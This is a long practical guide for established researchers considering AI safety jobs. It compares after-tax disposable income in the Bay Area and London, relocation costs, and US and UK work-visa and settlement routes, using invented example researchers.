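At the middle of each pay range, someone in San Francisco earns 30% more than a remote colleague elsewhere in the United States. Someone in London earns about 20% less than someone in San Francisco, at $1.30 to the pound.

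### What a salary leaves after the main bills

Disposable income here means what a household has left after tax, housing, childcare and health costs. It still has to pay for food, transport, clothes, flights home and savings.

The calculation compares a single person with a family of four with one earner and two children at school, like the mathematician's family if the partner could not work. For the Bay Area, it uses salaries of $180,000 at a nonprofit and $400,000 at a lab. The London salaries are 20% lower, at £110,000 and £245,000. The 20% difference comes from nonprofit job adverts, so the London lab salary is a guess.

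Rents, childcare and health costs are round assumptions that candidates should replace with current quotes. The assumed Bay Area rent is $3,000 a month for one bedroom and $5,500 for three. The tax estimate uses 2026 rates and includes social security contributions, but ignores pension saving and credits for children. The figures exclude shares and bonuses.

| Bay Area, per year | Single, nonprofit | Single, lab | Family, nonprofit | Family, lab |
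|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $180,000 | $400,000 | $180,000 | $400,000 |
| Tax | −$61,000 | −$160,000 | −$46,000 | −$126,000 |
| Rent | −$36,000 | −$36,000 | −$66,000 | −$66,000 |
| Childcare | – | – | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| Health | −$3,000 | −$3,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Left over | $80,000 | $201,000 | $43,000 | $183,000 |

In London, the assumed rents are £2,000 and £3,200 a month, and tenants also pay council tax, a local charge. The National Health Service covers most treatment, so the health row is mainly for dentistry and prescriptions. The charge many migrants pay towards the service comes under visa fees.

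| London, per year | Single, nonprofit | Single, lab | Family, nonprofit | Family, lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | £110,000 | £245,000 | £110,000 | £245,000 |
| Tax | −£38,000 | −£103,000 | −£38,000 | −£103,000 |
| Rent and council tax | −£26,000 | −£26,000 | −£41,000 | −£41,000 |
| Childcare | – | – | −£8,000 | −£8,000 |
| Health | −£1,000 | −£1,000 | −£2,000 | −£2,000 |
| Left over | £45,000 | £115,000 | £21,000 | £91,000 |
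| In dollars | $59,000 | $150,000 | $27,000 | $118,000 |

A single person can live comfortably on any of these salaries. The family on a nonprofit salary has about $3,600 a month left in the Bay Area and £1,750 in London, which is tight for four people. If the younger child were still at nursery, childcare in the Bay Area might cost $30,000 instead of $15,000, which would leave the family $28,000 for the year.

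Tax explains some of the difference between the cities. An American married couple can file one return together, which saves this family $15,000 on the nonprofit salary. Britain taxes each partner separately, so a sole earner with a family pays as much as someone who lives alone. Britain also withdraws its tax-free allowance between £100,000 and £125,140, so an employee keeps only 38p of each extra pound earned in that range. Someone offered £110,000 may do better to ask for a bigger employer pension contribution than for a small raise.

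The mathematician would take home about £48,000 on AISI's lowest salary, £65,000. The family's housing, childcare and health costs come to £51,000 before food, so they couldn't afford to accept that offer unless the partner also earned or they lived somewhere cheaper.

Employees' health costs vary a lot between American employers. The *Content Project Manager* job pays only $90,000 to $120,000, but the employer provides health insurance for dependants. This cover could remove much of the $10,000 in the table, so a parent should ask what the plan costs for the whole family.

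### The salary at which a family breaks even

Suppose a professor in the American Midwest earns $140,000, as the physicist does, but has a partner at home and two children at school. The family pays about $29,000 in tax, $26,000 in rent, $8,000 for after-school care and $10,000 in health costs, which leaves $67,000.

To have the same amount left in the Bay Area, the family must also cover $91,000 of rent, childcare and health costs there:

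take-home pay needed = $67,000 + $91,000 = $158,000

The professor needs a salary of about $217,000 to get that much take-home pay, so breaking even requires a 55% raise. In London, the break-even salary is about £171,000 ($222,000), which is more than AISI's top salary.

The physicist lives alone and needs a much smaller raise. With a Midwestern rent of $16,000, the physicist has about $82,000 left now and would break even in the Bay Area at about $183,000, 31% more than the present salary. That is almost exactly the premium in the two nonprofit adverts. Because employers set the premium for the job and not the household, a 30% premium would roughly compensate the physicist but leave the family $35,000 short of its break-even salary.

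Many nonprofit salaries fall between these two break-even points. METR pays more than both. AI Safety Careers' *AI Safety Jobs* lists an infrastructure engineering job there at $257,800 to $340,900.

The family's break-even salary depends most on rent. Each extra $500 a month in the Bay Area raises it by about $9,000. A family that already owns its Midwestern house, or has a cheap mortgage, needs considerably more than $217,000. Living further out lowers the rent but adds a commute. *PSA*, an older post about where people close to the field live, describes a 45-minute train ride between San Francisco and Berkeley and places most of the related nonprofits on the Berkeley side. Several safety organisations now have offices in San Francisco, so it makes sense to sign the job contract before choosing a neighbourhood.

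The mathematician's comparison is harder because prices in India are so different. If tax, housing, school and health take $25,000 of the couple's $60,000, they have $35,000 left. On a Bay Area nonprofit salary they would have $43,000 left, but that would buy fewer meals, taxi rides and hours of domestic help than $35,000 does in India. They would probably live less comfortably even though their gross income would triple, but on a lab salary they would be much better off.

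### Paying for the move

Employers are vague about relocation money. OpenAI's standard job adverts, for example, have offered relocation assistance without naming a sum. Candidates should negotiate the amount before signing. They should also ask whether the employer pays the movers directly or refunds receipts, and whether they must repay the money if they leave within a year or two.

Researchers should ask who pays the tax on relocation money. In the United States, it counts as income for nearly all employees. A mathematician earning $180,000 would keep about $6,000 of a $10,000 payment, unless the employer adds enough to cover the tax. Britain exempts the first £8,000 of qualifying moving costs.

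These are plausible one-off costs for the mathematician's family in the Bay Area, again as round assumptions:

| One-off cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four flights | $5,000 |
| Shipping | $6,000 |
| One month in temporary housing | $6,000 |
| Rental deposit | $5,500 |
| Furniture | $5,000 |
| Used car | $15,000 |
| Total | $42,500 |

The move would take 71% of the family's $60,000 in savings, before visa fees. They would eventually get the deposit back and could sell the car, but they need the cash in the first weeks, when little of their only salary has arrived. On the nonprofit salary, the move would cost nearly as much as the family has left over in a year.

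The physicist needs no flights or visa and could hire a truck for a few thousand dollars. Selling a house would be the larger expense, since an agent's commission of 5% on a $300,000 house is $15,000. A professor who is only on leave may prefer to rent the house out.

Unlike the mathematician, the statistician faces small moving costs but has almost no savings to cover them. A $1,500 flight, a month in a rented room at $2,500, a $3,000 deposit and the first month's rent of $3,000 add up to $10,000, twice the statistician's savings. A job at $180,000 would repay that within weeks, but the statistician can't accept it unless the employer pays these bills directly or advances part of the first salary. A refund three months later would come too late.

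## Working legally in the United States

An established researcher has a better chance of getting a US work permit than most foreigners, because the rules favor people with publications, prizes and peer review experience. A researcher can still lose that advantage entirely because of their nationality.

A foreign researcher living abroad usually needs two approvals. The employer files a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides whether the job and the person qualify. The researcher then applies at a US consulate for a visa, the document that lets them travel to the border and ask to enter. The consulate can refuse the visa even after USCIS has approved the petition.

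The table lists the main routes. The fees are approximate, and lawyers may charge anything from $3,000 to $15,000 on top.

| Route | Who applies | Timing | Government fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B at a company | Employer | Lottery in March, start in October | $3,600 |
| H-1B at a university or research nonprofit | Employer | Any time of year, a few months | $1,000 |
| O-1A | Employer or agent | Any time, three to six months with preparation | $500–1,700 |
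| J-1 | Host institution and researcher | Any time, one to three months | $400 |
| EB-1A green card | Researcher | Months for a decision, then a queue for some countries | $1,000, more at the last stage |
| National interest waiver | Researcher | Months for a decision, then a longer queue | $1,000, more at the last stage |

For another $2,965, USCIS will act on most of these petitions within 15 working days, or 45 for a national interest waiver. The J-1 needs no USCIS petition.

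### The H-1B and its lottery

The H-1B is the standard permit for skilled employees. It lasts three years, and the employer can usually extend it to six. The job must normally require a degree in a particular field, as research posts do. USCIS turned down only 2.1% of H-1B petitions in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *Analysis of USCIS Denial Rates for High-Skilled Immigrants and Temporary Visas* (2026).

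The main difficulty with the H-1B visa is getting one of the limited places. The United States issues 65,000 a year and another 20,000 to people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). The extra 20,000 are only for people with a degree from an American university, so a foreign doctorate doesn't qualify. Employers enter their candidates in a lottery in March, and those selected can start in October at the earliest.

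Since 2026, the chance of winning the H-1B visa lottery has depended on pay. The government divides the wages for each occupation and area into four levels. A candidate whose salary is at the lowest level gets one entry, and a candidate at the highest level gets four. The government estimated that this would give candidates at the highest level a 61% chance of winning and those at the lowest a 15% chance.

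A lab salary of $400,000 should reach the top wage level. A nonprofit salary of $180,000 may not in the Bay Area, where computing wages are very high. A candidate with a 61% chance each year has about an 85% chance of winning at least once in two years, but may wait 19 months to start work.

Universities, their affiliated nonprofits, nonprofit research organisations and government research bodies don't have to use the H-1B lottery. A safety nonprofit can qualify if research is one of its fundamental activities. METR and FAR AI have a good case because they mainly do research. A charity that mostly runs courses or makes grants has a weak one, even if a few of its staff publish papers. USCIS decides petition by petition, so candidates should ask whether the employer has already obtained H-1Bs outside the lottery.

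OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are companies, so they have to use the H-1B lottery. A professor who comes to Yale on an H-1B and later gets an offer from Anthropic would normally have to enter the lottery. But a company can employ someone outside the lottery while that person keeps a qualifying job at a university or research nonprofit. A professor could therefore work part-time at a lab without giving up a university post.

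The administration has also proposed a large increase in the minimum wages for H-1B workers and for many employees who apply for permanent residence. This would hardly affect the labs, but universities and poorer nonprofits might no longer be able to afford foreign staff.

### What happened to the $100,000 fee

In September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B worker coming from abroad. The proclamation had no general exemption for universities or nonprofits, so an employer exempt from the H-1B lottery could still owe the fee.

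A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee that December, but another federal judge struck it down on 8 June 2026. On 24 July, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the June ruling while the government appealed (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump extended the proclamation in September, when it was due to expire. The extension didn't overturn the June ruling, but it meant the fee could take effect again if the government won its appeal.

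Meanwhile, the government tried a different legal basis. In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a $103,265 charge on every petition that counts towards the annual limit. The employer would pay it when filing, in addition to existing fees. The department presents the charge as a way to recover part of the cost of running the immigration system.

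Universities and qualifying research organisations would not pay the proposed H-1B fee, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee* (2026). The labs would, but METR probably wouldn't. The Department of Homeland Security expects to raise $8.8 billion a year, which is the fee multiplied by all 85,000 places, so it assumes that employers would still fill every place.

The public had 30 days to comment. The charge still appears to be a proposal as of early December 2026, so an employer filing now would probably owe neither fee. That could change before the lottery in March, so employers should check the Federal Register for a final rule.

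A lab could afford the fee. For a researcher on $400,000, it is about a quarter of the first year's salary, or 9% of the salary over three years. At a small company that pays $180,000, it is 57% of the first year's salary, so the company would probably hire an American or look for another type of permit.

### The O-1A and a professor who is new to AI

For many senior scientists, that other permit is the O-1A, which is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics. It has no annual limit, no lottery and no six-figure fee. It lasts up to three years, and the employer can extend it repeatedly, usually for a year at a time.

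An applicant needs either a major international prize or at least three of these eight kinds of evidence:

- prizes for excellence in the field
- membership of associations that require outstanding achievements
- coverage of their work in the press or professional publications
- judging the work of others
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- an essential role at a distinguished organisation
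- high pay

Most professors can probably meet three of the criteria. They have published papers, they have refereed for journals or examined doctoral students, and other experts can explain in letters why their results mattered. A USCIS officer then weighs all the evidence together and decides whether the person is near the top of the field.

A change of field makes this second step harder. Suppose a number theorist wants to study how neural networks represent information. Hundreds of citations may show that the applicant is a leader in number theory, but the officer needs to see acclaim in the area of the new job. The lawyer would have to define that area broadly enough to cover both fields, perhaps as the mathematics of complex systems. AI researchers would also have to write letters explaining how the old methods help with the new problem. A statistician could make this case much more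 easily than an ecologist.

A joint paper on AI, an invited talk or some refereeing for an AI conference before applying would each make the change of field look like a continuation of earlier work. Employers in AI safety would also like to see these.

Younger safety researchers often work on exactly the right subject but have few citations and no prizes, partly because much of the field publishes in preprints and online posts. A professor who is new to AI safety may therefore find it easier to get an O-1A than someone who has worked on it for three years. Philosophers fall somewhere in between, since even well-known ones get fewer citations than most scientists.

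USCIS approved 91% of O-1 petitions between April and June 2026, according to *USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (Espinoza Jaen, 2026), an article for the immigration law firm Manifest Law. This is encouraging, but it isn't a professor's own chance of approval, because O-1 statistics can include artists and athletes, and lawyers tend to discourage weak candidates from applying.

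Preparation takes longer than the decision, because collecting letters and documents may take two or three months. The permit ties the researcher to the employer that filed the petition, and a partner who comes along can't work on the dependant's permit.

### The J-1 and other temporary permits

The J-1 is an exchange visa and suits a sabbatical or a fellowship. A research scholar can stay for up to five years, though not in a tenure-track post. The visa requires a sponsor approved by the State Department. Most research universities are approved sponsors, but a nonprofit with 20 staff probably isn't and would have to work through one.

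Some J-1 holders have to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. This rule applies if a government paid for the exchange, or if the person's country and skills are on a State Department list. The department took India off the list in December 2024, so an Indian mathematician coming now would normally face the rule only if they took government money, such as a Fulbright grant. Researchers who are subject to the rule can ask for a waiver, but may wait many months for one.

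The two-year rule doesn't prevent someone from getting an O-1A, although they usually have to leave the country and apply at a consulate. Before accepting a J-1, a researcher should ask who is funding the post and whether the rule will apply, because a government fellowship could make it much harder to accept a permanent job afterwards.

Applicants can also expect questions about what they post online. The State Department began screening the social media of applicants for student and exchange visas in June 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Visa and immigration policy*.

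An L-1 lets a company transfer someone from a foreign office after a year of work there. It has no lottery, so it is a good alternative for researchers who could start at a lab's office in London or India. The National Foundation for American Policy found that USCIS denied 7.7% of L-1 petitions for staff with specialised knowledge in fiscal year 2025.

Citizens of some countries have additional options. Canadians and Mexicans can use the TN, which covers a list of professions including mathematician and statistician. Australians can use the E-3, and citizens of Chile and Singapore have a separate H-1B quota that rarely runs out. For a Canadian physicist, the TN is worth checking before spending months on an O-1A.

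### Applying for a green card without an employer

A green card gives permanent residence. Most people get a work-related one through an employer, but two routes let researchers apply for themselves.

The EB-1A is the permanent version of the O-1A. An applicant needs a major prize or three of ten kinds of evidence. Eight of these closely resemble those for the O-1A, and the other two are for artists. The applicant doesn't need a job offer but must plan to keep working in their area of extraordinary ability. As with the O-1A, this requirement is difficult for a number theorist moving into AI safety, and USCIS now seems to apply the EB-1A test much more strictly.

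A national interest waiver excuses people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability from the usual job offer requirement if their work would benefit the United States enough. Without the waiver, the employer normally has to show that no suitable American is available, which can take a year or more. The applicant must show that the planned work has merit and national importance, that they are well placed to do it, and that the country would gain from waiving the requirement.

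The national interest waiver is in principle better for someone changing fields, because the officer considers the applicant's plans as well as their past work. A physicist could describe planned research on the security of AI models and include letters from people who want to use the results. But the law doesn't define "national interest", so the decision depends heavily on the officer and on current policy.

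Espinoza Jaen's figures show how differently the three routes have fared since late 2024:

| Approval rate | O-1 | EB-1A | National interest waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 94.4% | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| January–March 2025 | 94.6% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| April–June 2025 | 93.8% | 66.5% | 54.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 92.7% | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 91.0% | 47.5% | 42.5% |
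| January–March 2026 | 91.2% | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 91.0% | 32.2% | 55.3% |

The chance of having an EB-1A petition approved has fallen from good to poor in 18 months. The approval rate for the national interest waiver was very low in the summer of 2025, but it has recovered and is now higher than the EB-1A's.

### Did the applicants get worse?

Some EB-1A applicants have probably bought evidence of their achievements. CBS News' *Demand for high-achiever visas fuels a pay-to-play industry* reports that quarterly EB-1A petitions tripled from about 2,500 in late 2021 to nearly 7,500 in the spring of 2025. Reporters found brokers who sold authorship of scientific papers to visa applicants. One offered a software engineer fourth authorship of a paper for $500, and another charged $500 for a citation. Several successful applicants had won the same business award, which immigration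 lawyers described as easy to get for a fee.

EB-1A applications grew mostly before the approval rate fell. According to the National Foundation for American Policy, USCIS decided 7,231 EB-1A cases in fiscal year 2022 and 16,934 in 2024, while the denial rate rose only from 22% to 28%. The denial rate then rose from 25% in the last quarter of 2024 to 47% in the third quarter of 2025, although USCIS decided about 4,300 cases in each of those quarters.

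A simple calculation shows how bad the new applicants would have to be. Suppose that applicants like those of late 2024 still won 74.7% of their cases, and that USCIS rejected everyone else. If *x* is the share of these additional, hopeless cases, the approval rate would be

74.7% × (1 − *x*) = 32.2%

which gives *x* = 57%. More than half of all the cases decided in spring 2026 would have to be hopeless ones of a kind that was absent 18 months earlier. That seems implausible, especially since a former USCIS lawyer told CBS News that the vast majority of EB-1A applicants are not fraudulent.

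The foundation blames the administration and points out that denials rose without any new regulation for these categories. It opposes many of the current restrictions, but its figures come from USCIS and match the law firm's for the quarters both cover. Stricter decisions probably explain most of the rise in denials, and weaker applications some of it.

The O-1 figures don't settle the matter. The O-1 has almost the same criteria, yet its approval rate hardly moved. Officers may be stricter about permanent residence than about temporary work. Or the O-1 may attract fewer applicants with bought publication records, because it requires an employer or agent, who would have little reason to back them.

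Honest professors are hurt either way, because officers have reason to distrust the evidence that professors rely on. A list of 80 papers with no explanation may now do little good, so it makes sense to explain how well regarded each journal and prize is, and to show who cited the work and why.

A senior researcher with a permanent job offer has a much safer route, the green card for outstanding professors and researchers. USCIS approved 1,342 of these petitions and denied 73 between October and December 2025, an approval rate of about 95%, according to VisaNation Law Group's *FY 2026 Approval Rates Show Increased Scutiny for EB-1A and EB-2 NIW*. It approved fewer than half of EB-1A petitions in the same three months.

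For an EB-1B green card, the employer has to apply, and the researcher needs at least three years of research or teaching experience and international recognition. Universities can use this route for tenured and tenure-track staff. Companies and nonprofits can use it if they have at least three full-time researchers and documented achievements, so most labs and the larger safety nonprofits should qualify. When negotiating a contract, candidates can ask the employer to promise to file the petition.

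### Hurdles that depend on nationality

An approved green-card petition doesn't always lead to a green card. The annual limit on work-related green cards was 140,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, and CBS News notes that no single country could normally receive more than 7% of them. India and Iceland therefore had the same limit of 9,800. Partners and children also count toward these limits, so the mathematician's family would need four green cards.

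An applicant's queue depends on their country of birth, so an Indian-born professor with a British passport still waits in the Indian queue. Someone whose partner was born elsewhere can sometimes use the partner's country instead. USCIS usually sets an applicant's place by the date it receives the first petition. Every month the State Department publishes a cut-off date for each country and category. According to UT Southwestern's *September 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026), applicants already in the United States could generally start the last stage that month only if their date was earlier than the cut-off.

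In January 2026, the cut-off date for people born in India was February 2023 in the category that includes the EB-1A and outstanding researchers, and July 2013 in the category that includes the national interest waiver. Applicants reaching the front of the queue had waited about three years in the first category and more than 12 in the second. The longer wait makes the waiver's higher approval rate of little use to most applicants born in India.

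Entry bans are more severe. A proclamation of 16 December 2025 bars nationals of 19 countries, including Iran, Syria and Sudan, from entering on almost any visa. Nationals of another 19, including Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania, can't enter as immigrants or on visitor, student or J-1 visas. Nationals of Turkmenistan can't enter as immigrants. Twenty-six of these 39 countries are in Africa.

USCIS has also suspended applications from people from the same 39 countries and has said it will review approvals it has granted them since January 2021. The National Foundation for American Policy describes several lawsuits challenging this, because the proclamation restricts entry and does not cover people already in the United States. Under the suspension, an Iranian physicist at an American university might be unable to change employer or get a green card, even if they never leave the country.

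Separately, the administration has paused immigrant visas for nationals of 75 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*. The list the State Department announced in January 2026 included Nigeria but not India. The pause affects people getting a green card through a consulate abroad. It doesn't cover temporary visas such as the O-1.

Export controls can restrict what a foreign researcher does after arriving. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Green-card holders are exempt from this rule. Employers filing an H-1B or O-1A petition must state whether they need an export licence for the researcher.

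Controls of this kind can extend to AI models. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted them from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 30 June 2026 after a security review. If the government restricted a lab's best model again, the lab might need a licence before some of its foreign staff could examine it. A safety researcher should ask about this before accepting a job, because testing that model may be their main reason for taking the job.

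### The researcher who could not return

In January 2026, Zifan Wang, a research scientist at Meta, announced a move from San Francisco to London because the United States had refused the visa Wang needed to return from a visit to China. Wang had lived in the United States for about seven years and held a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. The Org's career profile, *Zifan Wang*, lists work on AI safety at Meta and earlier jobs at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety.

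Wang had been working on an O-1 and was then refused an O-1 visa stamp, according to Wang's posts as reported in NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy*. Some headlines called this a denial of re-entry, which sounds like a decision at the border. Someone already in the country can work on an approved petition without a valid stamp, but needs one to return after most trips abroad.

Wang planned to continue working on AI safety in London, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Researcher Denied U.S. Reentry on O‑1 Visa, Relocates to London*. Neither Wang nor the press gave an official reason for the refusal, so it is unclear whether nationality, the subject of the research or something else was decisive. Other O-1 holders can't estimate their own risk of refusal from one case.

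Wang's case shows how much a trip home can put at risk. Courts rarely review a consulate's refusal, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the government can also revoke a visa after the holder has arrived. Researchers who need a new visa stamp should ask their employer before travelling whether they could work from another country if the consulate refuses. Wang had offers of help in London within days, but a researcher at a nonprofit whose only office is in Berkeley might lose the job.

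### Grants, independent work and government jobs

Some AI safety researchers live on foundation grants and have no employer, which makes it harder for foreigners to get a visa. The H-1B and the O-1A both require a petitioner in the United States, and the J-1 requires a host, but a foundation doesn't normally hire or supervise the people it funds, or file petitions for them. A visitor visa doesn't allow a researcher to move to the United States and live on a grant.

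The simplest solution is to find a university or nonprofit that will receive the grant and employ the researcher. The employer takes on legal duties, including paying the required wage for an H-1B, and may keep part of the grant to cover its costs. A US agent can also file an O-1A petition for someone who works for several clients, but the agent needs evidence of real work, and a single grant with no agreed tasks may not be enough. Some researchers set up their own US company to file for them, which leads to legal bills and more questions from USCIS.

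Independent researchers can apply for an EB-1A or a national interest waiver without an employer, but filing the petition doesn't let them live or work in the United States while they wait. Someone who leaves an H-1B job for a grant usually has up to 60 days to find a new employer, change to another status or leave the country, so it is safer to arrange the new permit before resigning.

Government jobs are mostly closed to foreigners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the closest American equivalent of AISI. Ordinary federal posts there and elsewhere generally require US citizenship, and a green card is usually not enough. Full security clearances also generally require citizenship. Some national laboratories are more open because contractors run them and can hire foreigners for unclassified research. Of the three invented researchers, only the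 physicist could apply for almost any of these jobs.

### Routes for the mathematician and the statistician

The Indian mathematician should try the O-1A first if a lab makes an offer. If the offer came in December, collecting the evidence might take until March, and the mathematician could start work in May or June if USCIS and the consulate both approve. The lab could also enter the H-1B lottery in March for $215 as a backup. At the top wage level, the mathematician would have roughly a 61% chance of starting in October, but the lab might have to pay the proposed $103,265 fee if it had become law by then.

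An offer from METR would probably make a work permit easier to get. If METR qualifies as a research organisation, it could sponsor the mathematician for an H-1B without the lottery, the new fee or any proof of extraordinary ability. A university could also do this. A year at a university on a J-1 would be quick to arrange but a poor choice for a family that hopes to stay, since the mathematician would need another permit when it ended.

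The family should start the green-card process as soon as possible, because the older child is 14 and will generally stop counting as a dependant at 21. If the employer files an outstanding-researcher petition in the first year and the queue stays at about three years, the child will be 17 or 18 when the family reaches the front. The queue for the waiver is 12 years, so the child would be 26 by then. Filing early helps even if the mathematician changes jobs, because a later petition can usually keep the earlier place in the queue.

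The entry ban rules out the J-1 for the Nigerian statistician and prevents arrival on an EB-1A or a waiver, which in principle leaves the O-1A and the H-1B. The O-1A would be difficult to get without prizes or international invitations, and a salary of $8,000 is not evidence of high pay. An H-1B at a research nonprofit would suit the statistician better, because it depends on the job and a relevant degree.

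Even then, USCIS might not process the employer's petition while processing is suspended for the 39 countries. A nonprofit that needs someone by the summer is unlikely to wait for a lawsuit to be decided. If the petition were approved, the statistician would probably receive a single-entry visa and have to apply for another after every visit to their parents in Nigeria. The parents couldn't come on visitor visas. The statistician would do better to ask employers about jobs outside the United States before spending any of their $5,000 in savings on an American application.

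## Working legally in the United Kingdom and other countries

Britain is the most practical alternative to the United States for many established researchers. London has the second-largest group of AI safety research jobs, and the main British visa for academics has no lottery and no queue by country of birth. Applicants can get one within about five weeks. The main drawback is the price, because a family must pay for its whole stay before travelling.

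### The Global Talent visa

The Global Talent visa is for people whom an expert body endorses as leaders or potential leaders in their field. The UK government's guide, *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*, lists four ways for academics to get an endorsement. Winners of certain major prizes don't need one.

| Route to endorsement | What the applicant needs | Usual decision time |
|---|---|---|
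| Job offer | A post leading or mainly doing research at an approved university or institute | 2 weeks |
| Fellowship | An eligible individual fellowship, current or finished within the last five years | 2 weeks |
| Research grant | A role on a grant from an approved funder, at an approved institution | 2 weeks |
| Peer review | A doctorate or equivalent experience, current research and a strong record | 5 weeks |

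Three national academies (the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Royal Society) handle the job-offer route and run the peer review, according to the British Academy's *Global Talent Visa* page. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, handles the grant route. That route covers the lead scientist as well as postdoctoral researchers and others whose roles appear in the grant application, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global talent* guide.

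Suppose a British university offers the invented mathematician a post in a safety research group. The application would go like this:

1. The university confirms the appointment in writing.
2. The mathematician applies for endorsement and pays £561.
3. One of the academies checks that the post qualifies, usually within two weeks.
4. The family applies for visas and pays the remaining fees and a health charge. People living in India or Nigeria also need a tuberculosis test.
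5. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, usually decides within three weeks.

An offer from a company is less straightforward, because the job-offer route is only for approved universities and research institutes. In August 2026 the government let more than 100 companies back applicants for the first time (Alencar, 2026, *Private firms to recommend global talent visa picks for first time*). They include AstraZeneca, the chip designer Arm and some research start-ups. A candidate for a job at Google DeepMind or Apollo Research should ask whether the employer is one of them. A small nonprofit may not be an approved institution either. UK Visas and Immigration's *UKRI endorsement* (2020) links to the list of approved hosts for the grant route, which the agency last updated in June 2026.

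Anyone whose employer isn't approved can still use peer review, which requires no job offer. Applicants must be active researchers in a university, an institute or industry, according to a guide on the legal site Mondaq. This route should suit people who are changing fields, because a British reviewer can endorse a number theorist for number theory, while an American officer judging an O-1A petition looks for acclaim in the area of the new job. The new work should keep some connection to the old, though, because the rules for renewal and settlement have required earnings linked to the endorsed field.

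The visa does not tie holders to an employer, because the endorsing body vouches for them instead. They can take a job, work for themselves or run a company, and they can change or leave a job without telling the Home Office. This makes the visa unusually good for independent researchers who live on foundation grants. It lasts up to five years, and holders can renew it as often as they like. It has no minimum salary or English test.

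### The Skilled Worker visa

Researchers who can't get an endorsement usually need a Skilled Worker visa. The employer must hold a sponsor licence and meet a minimum salary requirement. The general minimum rose to £41,700 in July 2025, and some occupations have a higher one.

| | Global Talent | Skilled Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the researcher | Endorsing body | Licensed employer |
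| Minimum salary | None | Usually £41,700 or more |
| English test for new applicants | None | B2, upper intermediate |
| If the job ends | The visa continues | Usually 60 days to find a new sponsor |
| Fee for a five-year visa from abroad | £766 | £1,618 |

New Skilled Workers must meet the B2 English requirement from 8 January 2026, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Forsters' *Upcoming changes to Home Office fees from 8 April 2026* (2026) is the source for the Skilled Worker fee, and also lists a sponsor licence at £611 for a small organisation and £1,682 for a large one. Most employers also pay a levy of up to £1,320 a year for each worker, although some research occupations are exempt. A House of Commons Library briefing, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, estimates that sponsoring someone for five years can cost a small business about £10,000 in total.

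The salary rule could complicate an offer at AISI's lowest level. The institute pays a base salary of £39,850 there and the rest as an allowance, which the visa rules generally don't count. The rules do lower the minimum salary for some people with doctorates. A candidate at that level should ask which visa the institute expects them to use.

Sponsoring workers will become easier for employers from spring 2027, when the minimum salary for each occupation will fall from the median wage to the 25th percentile, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*. The government will also update the general minimum, so a nonprofit still can't be sure it will be able to sponsor someone on a low salary. The government is working towards giving the most highly skilled workers up to six months to find a new job, but this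 isn't yet a rule.

### When a researcher can settle

Settlement is the British form of permanent residence. Most people on work visas have been able to apply for it after five years, and Global Talent researchers after three. In November 2026 the government announced that the normal wait would rise to ten years, with faster routes for people who earn more.

People earning more than £50,271 can settle in the UK after five years and the highest earners after three, according to the Home Office's *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026). *How earned settlement will affect UK research* (Salmon, 2026) explains that the five-year route requires someone to have earned more than that amount in at least three of the previous five years. The three-year route is for people who earn more than £125,000 or belong to a "highest talent group".

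The government hasn't defined that group. Salmon thinks Global Talent holders will probably keep their three-year route, but the Home Office made the decision subject to advice from the Migration Advisory Committee. The committee's *Talent routes review* (2026), published on 17 November, found that the Global Talent route largely works and recommended only small changes, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. Researchers on this visa therefore seem unlikely to face a much longer wait, but planning a family's future around three years is risky until the rules are published.

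How soon Skilled Workers can settle now depends heavily on their pay. Every AISI salary is above £50,271, so the institute's staff should be able to settle after five years, and the very highest paid after three. Many university postdocs and technicians earn less than £50,271 and would wait ten years.

All applicants for settlement must also meet certain conditions, however high their salary, according to the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026). They need B2 English, so Global Talent holders who never took a language test may have to take one later. They must also pass the Life in the UK test and have no debts to the government. Even a police caution would lead to refusal, according to Right to Remain's *Making sense of the government’s earned settlement plans* (2026). Most applicants must have earned at least £12,571 a year for three years or more. Researchers living on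 a tax-free stipend should ask whether it counts, because the Home Office wants to see a record of National Insurance contributions, which people normally pay on earnings.

Right to Remain, a migrants' rights charity, expected the first rules in December 2026, to take effect in January 2027, with more changes over the following two years. The rules will also apply to people already in Britain. The Home Affairs Committee's *Routes to Settlement* (2026), published on 4 December, includes a letter in which the committee's chair complained that delays had left many people unable to make major life decisions. The government replied that for most people the question was when they would get permanent status, not whether they could stay.

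A partner who arrives with the main applicant will be able to settle at the same time. The government earlier proposed assessing partners separately, which could have left the mathematician's partner waiting ten years or more. A partner who follows later must complete the full period from their own arrival, so a couple has good reason to move together.

### What the mathematician's family pays in advance

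Each family member pays an application fee and the Immigration Health Surcharge, which gives migrants access to the National Health Service. The surcharge is £1,035 a year for an adult. The University of Oxford's *Endorsement and visa fees* page gives the rate for children under 18 as £776. The family must pay the surcharge for every year of the visa when they apply.

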